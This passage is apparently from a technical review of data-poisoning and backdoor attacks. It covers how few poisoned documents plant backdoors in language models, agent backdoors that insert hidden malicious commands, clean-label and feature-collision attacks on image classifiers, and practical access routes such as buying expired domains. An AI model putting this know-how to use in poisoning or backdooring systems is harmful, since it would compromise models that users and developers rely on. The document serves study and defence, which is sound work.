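The study tested only three amounts of poison, so its final results give only a rough estimate of the threshold. The number of poisoned documents required could have risen from just over 100 in the smallest model to 250 in the largest. Charts from Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, show when each model acquired the backdoor, and they suggest that larger models needed no more poisoned documents, and perhaps fewer. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to respond after training on about 100 to 125 of them, and the 600-million-parameter model after about 150 to 250.

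Model size and corpus size grew together in these runs, so larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples could have hidden the effect of diluting the poison with more clean text. The runs with half and twice the text separate these effects by varying corpus size at a fixed model size. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor response began at about the same number of poisoned documents whether the model trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens.

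Souly and colleagues then resumed the training of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, to plant a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into *batches*, the groups of examples that the model processes before each update. The team hypothesises that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison. In a separate test with batches made up entirely of poison, the attack worked after four batches at all three stages of training tested. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so this attack used about 4,100.

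### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues could vary the data size more widely in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. They could train OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo only through the company's fine-tuning service. On that model, a backdoor that caused a switch to German succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three training set sizes tested, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

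The team also searched for a formula that fits the results. For Llama, with k poisoned examples among n in total, they found

$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

According to this formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a training set of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. Other formulas could fit the same data points, so this one is unreliable for much larger training sets.

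In the Llama experiment, the researchers enlarged the training set by adding harmless instructions. They always included one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example. The number of examples most likely to counteract the backdoor therefore depended on the amount of poison, not on the size of the training set. A company that added thousands of extra refusals might need a separate experiment to measure their effect.

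The position of the poison also mattered, and spreading it evenly through fine-tuning worked best. When all of it came first, later clean training mostly removed the backdoor. About 100 examples were enough when they all came last and the learning rate was constant, but the attack failed if the learning rate had fallen close to zero by then. An attacker with only write access usually can't choose the position, but random shuffling spreads the poison evenly anyway.

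### Why a count is a different threat from a fraction

If a backdoor requires 0.1% of the training text to be poisoned, the number of documents an attacker must plant grows with the corpus. At the average document length that Souly and colleagues used, the attacker needs about 7,000 documents for the 600-million-parameter model and 155,000 for the 13-billion-parameter one, so training on more text protects the larger model. If a backdoor needs 250 documents regardless of corpus size, training on more text offers no such protection, and a developer who gathers text from more places gives the attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

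Poison is also harder to find when it makes up a smaller fraction of the data. If 0.1% of documents are poisoned, a defender who reads 10,000 at random can expect to find about ten poisoned ones. At 0.00016%, the defender would have to read about 625,000 to expect to find one. An automatic filter helps more. If it removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 25,000.

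Damage to the model's ordinary performance does depend on the fraction of training data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on randomly corrupted text and found that perplexity on clean text rose as a power of the poison fraction. They prove that the power should be two if the loss is smooth and training reaches a well-defined minimum, which matches the π² in the linear model. The measured power was not a whole number, which they attribute to rare but informative examples in the data. They did not test backdoors, and their poison fractions were larger than those in most attacks. But if the square law held, a fixed number of poisoned documents in a corpus 20 times larger would do 1/400 as much damage, so the backdoor would keep working with fewer side effects that might reveal it.

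Anthropic argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting any text into the training set, rather than getting in a particular number of documents. It reasons that an attacker who can guarantee that one web page gets in could make the page longer. The experiments don't settle whether that would work, because they varied the number of documents but not their length. The tests with dense batches suggest that poison in one place is less effective than the same amount spread out.

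### The budget laws predict a fixed fraction

Seddik and Seddik offer the feature-learning law as an explanation of the near-constant count, and this explanation can be checked against these results. If the corpus grows 20-fold while the number of poisoned documents stays fixed, π falls to a twentieth of its value. The required trigger strength then rises by a factor of √20 (about 4.5) under the linear law, and still rises by the fourth root of 20 (about 2.1) under the feature-learning law.

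Souly and colleagues, however, used the same trigger phrase throughout rather than a stronger one for larger models. With α and T fixed, success depends on π alone under both laws, so the attacker has to keep the fraction constant and plant 20 times as many documents in a corpus 20 times larger. In the example with S = 1.5, an attack that starts at 90% success and keeps the same count and trigger would fall to 16% in both the linear model and the quadratic neuron. The difference between the two exponents matters only to an attacker who can adjust the trigger's strength.

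The theory might still fit some of the results if larger models represent the phrase more distinctly. The phrase would then act like a trigger with a larger T, and an increase by a factor of 2.1 seems possible. This could explain the pre-training runs in which model and corpus grew together, but not the runs that changed only the amount of clean data, which changed a hundredfold in fine-tuning.

The theory omits several factors that could matter here. Seddik and Seddik assume unlimited training data, of which 250 documents would make up 0%. They also assume that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, so the order of the examples and the learning rate have no effect. Flynn and colleagues analyze finite training sets, but for linear classifiers that also reach the minimum. Language model pre-training typically uses each document only once or a few times and stops well before any minimum.

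### When clean data do not resist

The more important difference may be in the clean data. In the linear model, the penalty for putting weight on yellowness grows with the number of clean examples, so the number of poisoned examples has to grow too. There is no such penalty for a phrase that never appears in ordinary text. It corresponds to a direction that the clean data don't constrain, where T is unlimited and any poisoned fraction above zero is eventually enough. The number of poisoned examples needed then depends on how fast the model learns the trigger during training.

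Suppose some of the model's weights affect its output only when the trigger is present. Then only poisoned examples change those weights during training. After k poisoned examples, the weights have moved by roughly kηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the typical gradient, regardless of how many clean examples came in between.

A higher learning rate should therefore reduce the number of poisoned examples needed, and Souly and colleagues found that it does. When they raised the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo 16-fold, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20, a smaller drop than simple proportion would predict. Clean data also have some effect on the backdoor. Real networks use many of the same weights for triggered and ordinary text, and further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia.

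Learning theory gives a similar answer without following training step by step. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, treats planting a backdoor as learning a yes-or-no rule for whether the trigger is present. A standard bound states that a learner needs at most

$$m = O\left(\frac{d\,\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

examples to find a rule with an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d measures how flexible the family of possible rules is, and the bound assumes that one of those rules is exactly right and that the learner can find one that fits its data.

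If a fraction π of the examples contain the trigger, a rule that ignores the trigger altogether has an error rate of only π. To get nine in ten triggered inputs right, the learner must bring the error rate down to π/10. Setting ε = π/10 and multiplying the bound by π gives the number of poisoned examples:

$$\pi m = O\left(10\,d\,\log(10/\pi) + 10\log(1/\delta)\right)$$

This number grows only with the logarithm of 1/π. From the smallest model's standard training text to the largest model's, log(10/π) rises by about 25%, while a fixed fraction would require 22 times as many poisoned documents. Kaneko uses the bound for another purpose, to show that a defender with enough labelled examples can reconstruct the trigger rule, and warns that the bound is loose for large language models because d is so large. It can't predict the figure of 250, but it does show that we should expect a near-constant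 count when no clean example contradicts the trigger.

The fraction should matter more when ordinary text does contradict the poison. One example is *computational propaganda*, in which an attacker posts comments in public discussions so that a model trained on them will prefer one named entity to another. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poison fractions of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% raised a small model's preference for the attacker's choice by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points. At a given fraction, the shift was about the same in models of different sizes, particularly at the higher fractions. Ordinary text about the same entities probably weakens the preference, and more of it would weaken it further. But the experiment was not designed to separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their fraction, so it only weakly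 supports this explanation.

### Harder behaviours

Gibberish is easy to plant because the backdoor only has to disrupt the model's normal output. A backdoor that makes the model do something useful to the attacker has to redirect the model's abilities while leaving most of them working. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore argues that planting gibberish with 250 documents does not prove that the same number could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues do not claim that it could. They list more complex behaviours as an open question, and they did not show that their backdoors survive realistic post-training.

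An experiment with agents, models that act by issuing commands to other software, suggests that harder backdoor behaviors need more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to add a hidden malicious command to its normal work once the date reached a certain year. Across 161 training runs, they used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when almost half the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

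Near that threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The proportion of clean examples affected how often the backdoor also fired on ordinary requests. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models issued the malicious command on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

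Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training set. Their data support this only for large shares. With the most clean data, 750 poisoned examples still made up 19% of the training set, far above the poisoned fractions in pre-training, and the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the trigger. Kaneko compared two triggers of the same general form, each based on a secret key. The models learned the trigger when the key was a single secret position, but when the attacker drew the key at random from a much harder set, success stayed at chance level. An unusual trigger can still work with few poisoned examples. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%.

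The closest comparison for pre-training is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), in which Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes an agent run the attacker's command. The table compares the language-model results.

| Behaviour and stage | Poisoned examples | Poisoned tokens | Share of training data | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, pre-training, 13 billion parameters (Souly and colleagues) | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Perplexity up by more than 200 |
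| Switch to German, fine-tuning (Souly and colleagues) | 50–90 | Not stated | 0.05–9% | Over 80% |
| Hidden command, fine-tuning (Pallakonda and colleagues) | About 1,000 | Not stated | 24–56% | Often 90% or more |
| Attacker's command, pre-training, 4 billion parameters (Hu and colleagues) | About 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 11% or 93%, depending on the trigger |
| The same with less poison (Hu and colleagues) | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

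The first and last rows involve similar numbers of poisoned tokens, but the agent backdoor in the last row hardly works. Part of the gap may come from clean post-training, which the agent went through before testing and the gibberish models did not. The measure of success, however, favours the agent attack, because Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. All their models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the results can't show whether this harder backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed fraction of the training data.

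## Whether the attacker must know the learning algorithm

Whether an attacker must know the learning algorithm depends on whether the attack requires predicting how the model will respond to the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues used the same kind of poisoned document for every model size and did not have to make this prediction. Attackers who do make it need to know a good deal about the victim's training.

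### Poisoning as two nested optimisations

An attacker who wants the best possible poisoned examples has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. Let D be the clean training data, P the attacker's examples and θ(P) the parameters that training on both produces. The problem is

$$\max_{P}\; A\big(\theta(P)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}(D \cup P,\, \theta)$$

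where A measures how useful the finished model is to the attacker. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses this form for poisoning that lowers accuracy, so A is the model's loss on held-out data. For a backdoor, A would reward the target label on triggered inputs and correct labels on ordinary ones.

To predict the result of the victim's training, the attacker needs the clean data, the loss and the procedure that minimises it. The attacker must also calculate how changing a poisoned example changes the trained parameters. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) does this by computing gradients through a whole training run, in an attack meant to lower accuracy. Each update to the poisoned examples requires training a new model from random starting weights. The calculation is useful only if the attacker's training runs resemble the victim's.

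### Where the prediction is exact

For support vector machines, the attacker can calculate the response exactly, at least for small changes. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used the fact that such a classifier computes its score from a weighted sum over the training examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\, y_i\, K(x_i, x) + b$$

Here K measures the similarity of two inputs, and each weight aᵢ lies between zero and a fixed limit C. After training, examples well inside their own class have zero weight, examples too close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it have the full weight C, and examples exactly on the margin have weights in between.

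Suppose the attacker moves a poisoned example c very slightly. If no example changes group, those on the margin have to stay on it, so their scores cannot change. Let Q_ij = yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), and let the subscript s stand for the examples on the margin. Their weights and the offset b must then change so that

$$Q_{ss}\,da_s + y_s\,db = -a_c\,dQ_{sc}, \qquad y_s^\top da_s = 0$$

With m examples on the margin, the attacker has m + 1 linear equations in m + 1 unknowns. They solve these, move the poisoned example a small step in the direction that raises the error most, retrain the classifier and repeat.

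To use the equations, the attacker also has to know K and C, which belong to the learning algorithm, and Q_ss, which contains the victim's training examples. Biggio and colleagues say it is generally unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the training data, and they suggest using a substitute data set from the same source.

In their example runs, the classifier was trained on 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits. A single poisoned image raised its error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack began with a mislabelled copy of an ordinary digit, which did much less damage than the final image. By the end, the bottom of a mislabelled 7 had straightened, making the digit resemble a 1. The attack is not a backdoor, because the errors affect ordinary digits.

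### Why a dirty-label trigger needs no prediction

An attacker who puts stickers on stop signs and relabels them "speed limit" can leave the training optimization to the victim. A learner that fits its training data well will label those signs "speed limit", and the sticker distinguishes them from ordinary stop signs. The attacker cannot predict the trained parameters but can expect the model to give triggered inputs the attacker's chosen label. This is why Chen and colleagues' attacker could succeed without knowing the architecture or any of the training data.

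The learning algorithm still affects how difficult the attack is. An attacker needs a stronger trigger for a linear classifier than for a network that learns features, and a large penalty on weights slows the learning of a backdoor. An attacker who doesn't know these details may use too much poisoned data or too little.

The choice of which examples to poison can also make a large difference. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to plant three backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model. They kept the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples the attacker poisoned.

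Testing every possible set is impossible, because choosing nine examples from 900 candidates allows about 10²¹ sets and each test takes a complete fine-tuning run. Muhamed and colleagues therefore trained a small model on the results of a few hundred runs to predict how well a set would work, and tested only the sets it ranked highest. On average, the attack success rate was 30 percentage points higher than with the strongest methods based on influence scores. Those methods usually require the victim model's gradients or internal features, and they ignore how the examples in a set affect one another.

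The attacker in this experiment must be able to run the fine-tuning but doesn't need to know how it works. The method also worked on Kimi-K2.5, which the team fine-tuned only through an outside interface. Predictions learned from small runs helped choose examples for full-sized runs. An attacker with only write access would have to do the trial runs on a stand-in model.

### Why correct labels make the attack harder

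In a clean-label attack on the graph paper, the attacker puts the sticker on speed-limit signs and keeps their label, so the poisoned points are centred at (−S, α). With S = 1.5, the unpoisoned classifier already gives that centre a score of −0.69. The label is −1, so the error is only 0.31, compared with 1.69 for relabelled stop signs, and the poison has less than a fifth of the pull on the boundary.

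The pull also ends sooner, because the score at the centre of the poisoned cloud matches the label once it has fallen by 0.31. A sticker of the same strength can therefore lower an average stop sign's score by at most 0.31, from 0.69 to 0.38, which still means "stop". When poison is rare, this limits the success rate to about 20%, while relabelled stop signs allow 98.5%.

These figures apply to a linear model with squared loss, and networks can do much better. But a network still gains little by learning the sticker, because the sign's redness already explains the label.

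One remedy is to make the ordinary features less useful. In the label-consistent attack, the attacker first alters images of the target class so that they are hard for a network to classify, and then adds the trigger. Another remedy is to alter a correctly labelled image so that its internal representation in the network resembles that of a different image. The attacker needs a network to calculate either kind of alteration, so knowing the victim's model becomes useful.

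### Colliding in feature space

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced the second remedy as *feature collision*. Their attacker wants a network to label one particular photograph t, such as a fish, as a dog. The attacker can't alter that photograph later, so this is targeted poisoning and not a backdoor. Starting from a photograph b of a dog, the attacker looks for a poisoned image

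$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \|\phi(x) - \phi(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

where φ(x) is the list of features that the network passes to its last layer. The first term makes the features of the poisoned image similar to those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, so a human checker labels it "dog". During training, the boundary in feature space has to move until the poisoned image is on the dog side. The fish has almost the same features, so it ends up there too.

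The attacker must know φ, including the network's weights, but doesn't need to know any of the victim's training data. Shafahi and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because many developers take a public, pre-trained network and train only a new last layer.

"Poison Frogs!" tested a poisoning attack on InceptionV3, a standard image network, with 1,800 clean photographs of dogs and fish. Each attack used one poisoned image to target one of 1,099 test photographs, and every attack succeeded. The boundary in feature space rotated by 23 degrees on average, but accuracy on other photographs fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. Most of the rotation happened during the first pass through the data, so the attack probably doesn't depend on the exact training settings.

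The success rate was perfect partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image exactly, whatever its label. Shafahi and colleagues say that a perfect success rate is not generally possible.

When all layers of a smaller network could learn during training on CIFAR-10, a single poisoned frog failed to make the network classify an airplane as a frog. Training corrected the earlier layers until the poisoned image had frog features again, while the airplane kept its own. The team then used 50 poisoned images made from different originals, each with a faint copy of the target photograph blended in. About 60% of these attacks succeeded when the attacker wanted a bird labelled as a dog.

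In these successful attacks, the last layer's boundary rotated by only a fraction of a degree. Training changed the earlier layers, which moved the target's features across that boundary. The decision boundary in pixel space still shifted, because the same photograph was now on the other side of it. The change in the last layer's angle therefore measures the boundary shift only when the features are fixed.

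### A backdoor whose trigger never appears in training

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) uses feature collision to plant a backdoor. The poisoned images look like the target class and are labeled correctly, but their features resemble those of source-class images with a trigger patch. The victim never sees the patch during training. To make the backdoor work on new photographs, the attacker matches the poisoned images' features to those of many source images with the patch in random places.

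Saha and colleagues tested their attack on ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, using an older network, AlexNet. The victim retrained only the last layer. The attacker added 100 poisoned images to the 800 clean ones of the target class. Accuracy on source images with the patch fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 99.3% to 98.2%. A plot of the features shows the boundary shifting so that some of the patched images end up on the target side.

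In the same setting, 100 relabelled images with a visible patch, as in *BadNets*, reduced accuracy on patched images to 42.4%. Hiding the trigger and the wrong labels therefore barely reduced the attack's success, but it required the victim's feature extractor. The attacker did not need the victim's training images, because the team made the poison from a separate set.

The attack was weaker when the victim retrained more layers. In one version, the model's accuracy on patched images was 50% after retraining the last layer and 65% after retraining three. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the method does not work on networks trained from scratch, which have no fixed features for the attacker to match.

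Sleeper Agent, their own attack, does work there. It uses gradient matching, in which the attacker chooses poisoned images that push the parameters in nearly the same direction as training directly for the attacker's goal would. The attacker also retrains a network while constructing the poison, so that the calculation accounts for changes in the features. The attack also succeeded in black-box tests, so the attacker can construct the poison with a surrogate instead of the victim's network.

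### What transfers from a surrogate

A surrogate model helps only if poison designed for it also works on the victim's model. Two networks trained for the same task can compute different features, so images that are close together in one network's feature space may be far apart in the other's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses this problem by designing the poison against several networks at once.

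The convex polytope method uses several poisoned images whose features surround those of the target, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. If a linear last layer puts all the poisoned images on one side of its boundary, any weighted average of their features must be on that side too. The attacker therefore doesn't need a poisoned image whose features match the target's exactly, but the target must lie among the poisoned images in the victim's features as well as in the surrogates'.

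Models with architectures similar to the victim's make good surrogates. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) used surrogates to decide which texts to poison. Selections made with any of three related language models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) worked well on the other two. Selections made with an LSTM, an older type of network, generally had lower success on those three models, particularly for film reviews. To choose which texts to poison, an attacker may therefore need to know only that the victim uses a modern language model.

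### Taking the attacker's knowledge away

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, measured the value of each kind of knowledge separately. The name stands for features, algorithms, instances (training examples) and leverage (the features that the attacker can alter). Their attack, StingRay, uses correctly labelled examples to change the answer for one chosen input, so it is targeted poisoning. They ran it against an image classifier and a detector of malicious Android apps:

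| What the attacker doesn't know | Success on images | Success on malware |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 70% | 50% |
| The exact architecture or algorithm | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| The victim's training examples | 62–69% | 21–29% |
| Some of the features | 63–71% | 3–12% |

Not knowing the algorithm hurt the attack less than not knowing the features in the malware test, and it hardly hurt the attack at all in the image test. A malware detector may use features that outsiders don't know about, such as an app's reputation. Without those features, the attacker's surrogate model was so inaccurate that 77% to 79% of attacks appeared to succeed on the surrogate, while at most 12% succeeded on the victim. An attacker who cannot query the victim would not notice this gap.

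However, the attackers were only mildly ignorant of the algorithm. The image surrogates were shallower or narrower versions of the victim's network, and both malware surrogates were linear classifiers like the victim's. The image attack also updated a trained network with batches in which at least one example in eight was poisoned, and someone with only write access could not normally arrange such a high concentration.

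Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested larger differences between the surrogate and the victim. They first recreated the original conditions of four published clean-label attacks, which succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time. They then compared six attacks under common conditions on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by at most 8 on a 255-point scale.

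In one test, the victim trained a new last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker had a ResNet-18, and the victim used either the same network or one of two architectures the attacker had not seen. In the other, the victim trained a whole network from scratch with 500 poisoned images:

| Attack | Known network | Unseen network | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
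| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope, a later version | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew, by gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

Bullseye polytope's success rate fell by nine-tenths when the architecture changed. The two backdoor attacks did badly even on the known network, so their results are little evidence of how much knowing the network helps. They probably did badly partly because the common test conditions limited them to smaller pixel changes than the original tests did, and limited the hidden trigger attack to a smaller patch.

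Ordinary training settings also mattered. Many developers randomly flip and crop training images to add variety. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added this step to the original conditions, the success rate fell from 92% to 51% for the feature collision attack and from 88% to 19% for the convex polytope attack. Knowing the architecture is therefore not always enough for an attack that relies on a precise arrangement of features.

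Later clean-label attacks are less fragile. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, black-box attacks succeeded about as often as white-box ones, although the attacker's substitute data came from the same distribution as the victim's data.

### Replacing knowledge of the victim with knowledge of photographs

In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a clean-label trigger without a surrogate model, training data or numerical search. Their attacker knows only that the victim model classifies natural photographs. Of ten earlier clean-label attacks they list, nine needed a trained model or an optimisation procedure to design the poison, and eight needed data.

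The design starts from the idea that a trigger should stand out from natural variation as much as possible. For a pattern δ, with a limit on how much any pixel may change, the attacker maximises

$$\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

which has the same form as T² in the linear model. Calculating it exactly would require the covariance Σ of the victim's images. Yang and colleagues instead assume that neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, as they do in most photographs. The best pattern is then the one that contradicts this most strongly, with alternating lighter and darker pixels.

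For the two neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.99, a trigger that brightens only one has a T of about 35. A trigger of the same length that brightens one and darkens the other has a T of 50, because neighbouring pixels in ordinary images rarely differ this way.

The attack succeeded up to 95.7% of the time with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, 0.04% of the training set. No pixel changed by more than 10 steps out of 255. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the attack succeeded over 83% of the time with 520 poisoned images, which are 0.4% of the whole set but about 40% of the target class if all classes are the same size. The attacker also needs clean images of the target class to alter, and Yang and colleagues give their attacker access to every such image in the training set.

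The result shows that a clean-label attack can work without knowledge of the learning algorithm, but not that any regular pattern would work. SIG, an earlier attack with a fixed wave pattern, also needs no surrogate, but Yang and colleagues found such attacks much less effective at low poison fractions.

### One example without seeing the data

The evidence for the attacks above is experimental, but Peinemann and colleagues prove that a single poisoned example can be enough. Earlier proofs for one example assumed an omniscient attacker. In a linear model, an attacker who knows all the clean data can calculate one example whose gradient cancels the combined gradient of the clean data at any chosen parameters, and training then ends there.

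Peinemann and colleagues remove the need to know individual examples. Their attacker knows the architecture, the learning algorithm and its regularisation constant C, the number n of training examples, the greatest length R of any clean input and a limit B on the size of the model's scores. The learner is a linear classifier f that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f\|^2 + C\sum_i \max\left(0,\, 1 - y_i f^\top x_i\right)$$

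The attacker picks a random direction and adds one example x_p of length r in that direction, with the label +1. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to every training example. Let τ be an upper limit on the absolute cosine of the angle between x_p and any of the original training examples. For 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, a limit of τ = 0.1 holds with a probability of about 99%.

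At the minimum, the classifier f is C times the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples that it has not yet fitted with a margin of one. Suppose x_p is among them. Its own contribution to its score is Cr², and the n clean examples can lower that score by at most CnτRr. The score is therefore at least C(r² − nτRr). If this is greater than one, the classifier has fitted x_p after all, which contradicts the assumption. Solving for r gives the bound in the theorem:

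$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \tfrac{4}{C}}\right)$$

At test time, the attacker adds B times x_p to an input. The input's own score is at least −B, and the trigger adds at least B, so the total can't be negative and the classifier outputs +1.

For n = 1,000, R = 1, C = 1 and τ = 0.1, the bound is

$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(100 + \sqrt{10{,}004}\right) \approx 100$$

The poisoned example has to be about a hundred times as long as the longest clean one, and the trigger B times longer still. If the attacker knows just one direction in which the clean data have no component, such as a pixel that is always black, τ is zero and the bound falls to 1/√C = 1, which makes the required example a hundred times shorter.

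In this theorem, the attacker needs to know the algorithm only to guarantee that the attack will work, and even then doesn't need exact values. The bound rises with n and R and falls with C, so high guesses for n and R and a low guess for C give an example that is long enough. An attacker with no idea of these values can still submit the same kind of example but can't calculate whether it will work.

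An attacker who does not know the learning algorithm has to use an example that is an obvious outlier. A victim who knows that every legitimate input has a length of at most 1 can discard an example with a length of 100, and a format with a fixed range of pixel values may not allow such an example at all. Peinemann and colleagues state that they do not study detection.

The bound is pessimistic because it covers the case where all the clean examples oppose the poison at once. In practice, a single poisoned example gave a 100% success rate across five classification data sets. For spam messages and CIFAR-10 images, that example was no longer than the longest clean input. But the CIFAR-10 trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image, so the attack would still be hard to carry out with real photographs.

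Peinemann and colleagues extend the theorem to networks with several layers, where the attacker also needs a limit on how quickly the output changes near x_p. The proof requires very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values (lazy training), so it doesn't cover the feature learning that makes ordinary networks easier to backdoor. For models that predict a number, the attacker also has to query the trained model to set the exact strength of the trigger.

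### Knowledge, number and visibility

An attacker can often make up for missing knowledge with more poisoned examples or with more conspicuous ones. The table compares the results, although the attacks have different goals and victims:

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Poisoned examples | What an inspector could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses on faces (Chen and colleagues) | The task; has similar photographs | 57 in about 600,000 frames | Wrong names and, in some cases, visible glasses |
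| Feature collision, last layer only (Shafahi and colleagues) | The pre-trained network and its weights | 1 in 1,801 | Slight changes to a correctly labelled image |
| Hidden trigger, last layer only (Saha and colleagues) | The pre-trained network and its weights | 100 beside 800 clean target images | Slight changes to correctly labelled images |
| Checkerboard (Yang and colleagues) | Typical properties of photographs; has target-class images | 20 in 50,000 | A faint, repeated pattern |
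| Random direction (Peinemann and colleagues) | Algorithm, settings and limits on the data | 1 | An example that may be far too long |
| Unused direction (Peinemann and colleagues) | The same, and a direction the data don't use | 1 | A value where clean data never vary |

Using wrong labels requires the least calculation from the attacker, but a person checking the data can spot them. With correct labels, the attacker usually has to know the victim's features or have a close substitute. In the hidden trigger attack, making the poison more visible helped the attacker very little. Doubling the permitted change to each pixel from 16 to 32 steps reduced accuracy on triggered images only from 44% to 42%, while increasing the number of poisoned images from 100 to 400 reduced it to 21%.

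## How attackers get access to training in practice

A real attacker has to find a way into the training set, which researchers provided in most of the experiments so far. The opportunities range from a web page that a developer happens to collect to a finished model that the developer downloads, and many are open to people who own none of the victim's data.

The training data control described in NIST's 2025 taxonomy corresponds to write access. Control of the model's parameters or the source code, which includes the random number generator and any third-party libraries, amounts to training control.

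| Route | Who could use it | Read access | Write access | Training control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Anyone who can publish or edit a page | Other public pages | Their own pages and edits | No |
| Shared datasets | Contributors, maintainers, owners of linked websites | Usually the whole dataset | Their own part of it | No |
| Crowdsourced labels | Hired annotators | The examples they label | Labels, sometimes texts | No |
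| User feedback | Anyone with an account | Their own conversations | Their own prompts and ratings | No |
| Outsourced training | The contractor | Everything the customer supplies | Everything | Yes |
| Downloaded models | The publisher, or anyone who republishes a copy | Not the victim's own data | All data used before the download | Yes, until the download |
| Insiders | Employees | Depends on the job | Depends on the job | Sometimes |

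### Public pages and expired domains

Publishing a web page is the easiest way to gain write access to training data, but the publisher can't be sure that a developer will collect the page or keep it after filtering. The number of pages needed also varies widely. A few hundred documents were enough for the gibberish backdoor, while Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor needed about 500,000 to work well.

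In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to guarantee that poisoned examples get into a training set. They first studied image datasets that are too large, or legally too awkward, to share as files. The maintainers instead publish an index of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. Those images can change after the index is published. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can register it and choose which images appear at its addresses. The team calls this *split-view poisoning*, because the maintainer and the later user see different images at the same address.

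In 2022, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets and counted the images on domains that had expired and were for sale. These are the figures for six of them:

| Dataset | Year | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | At least 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% | At least 7 |
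| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | At least 29 |
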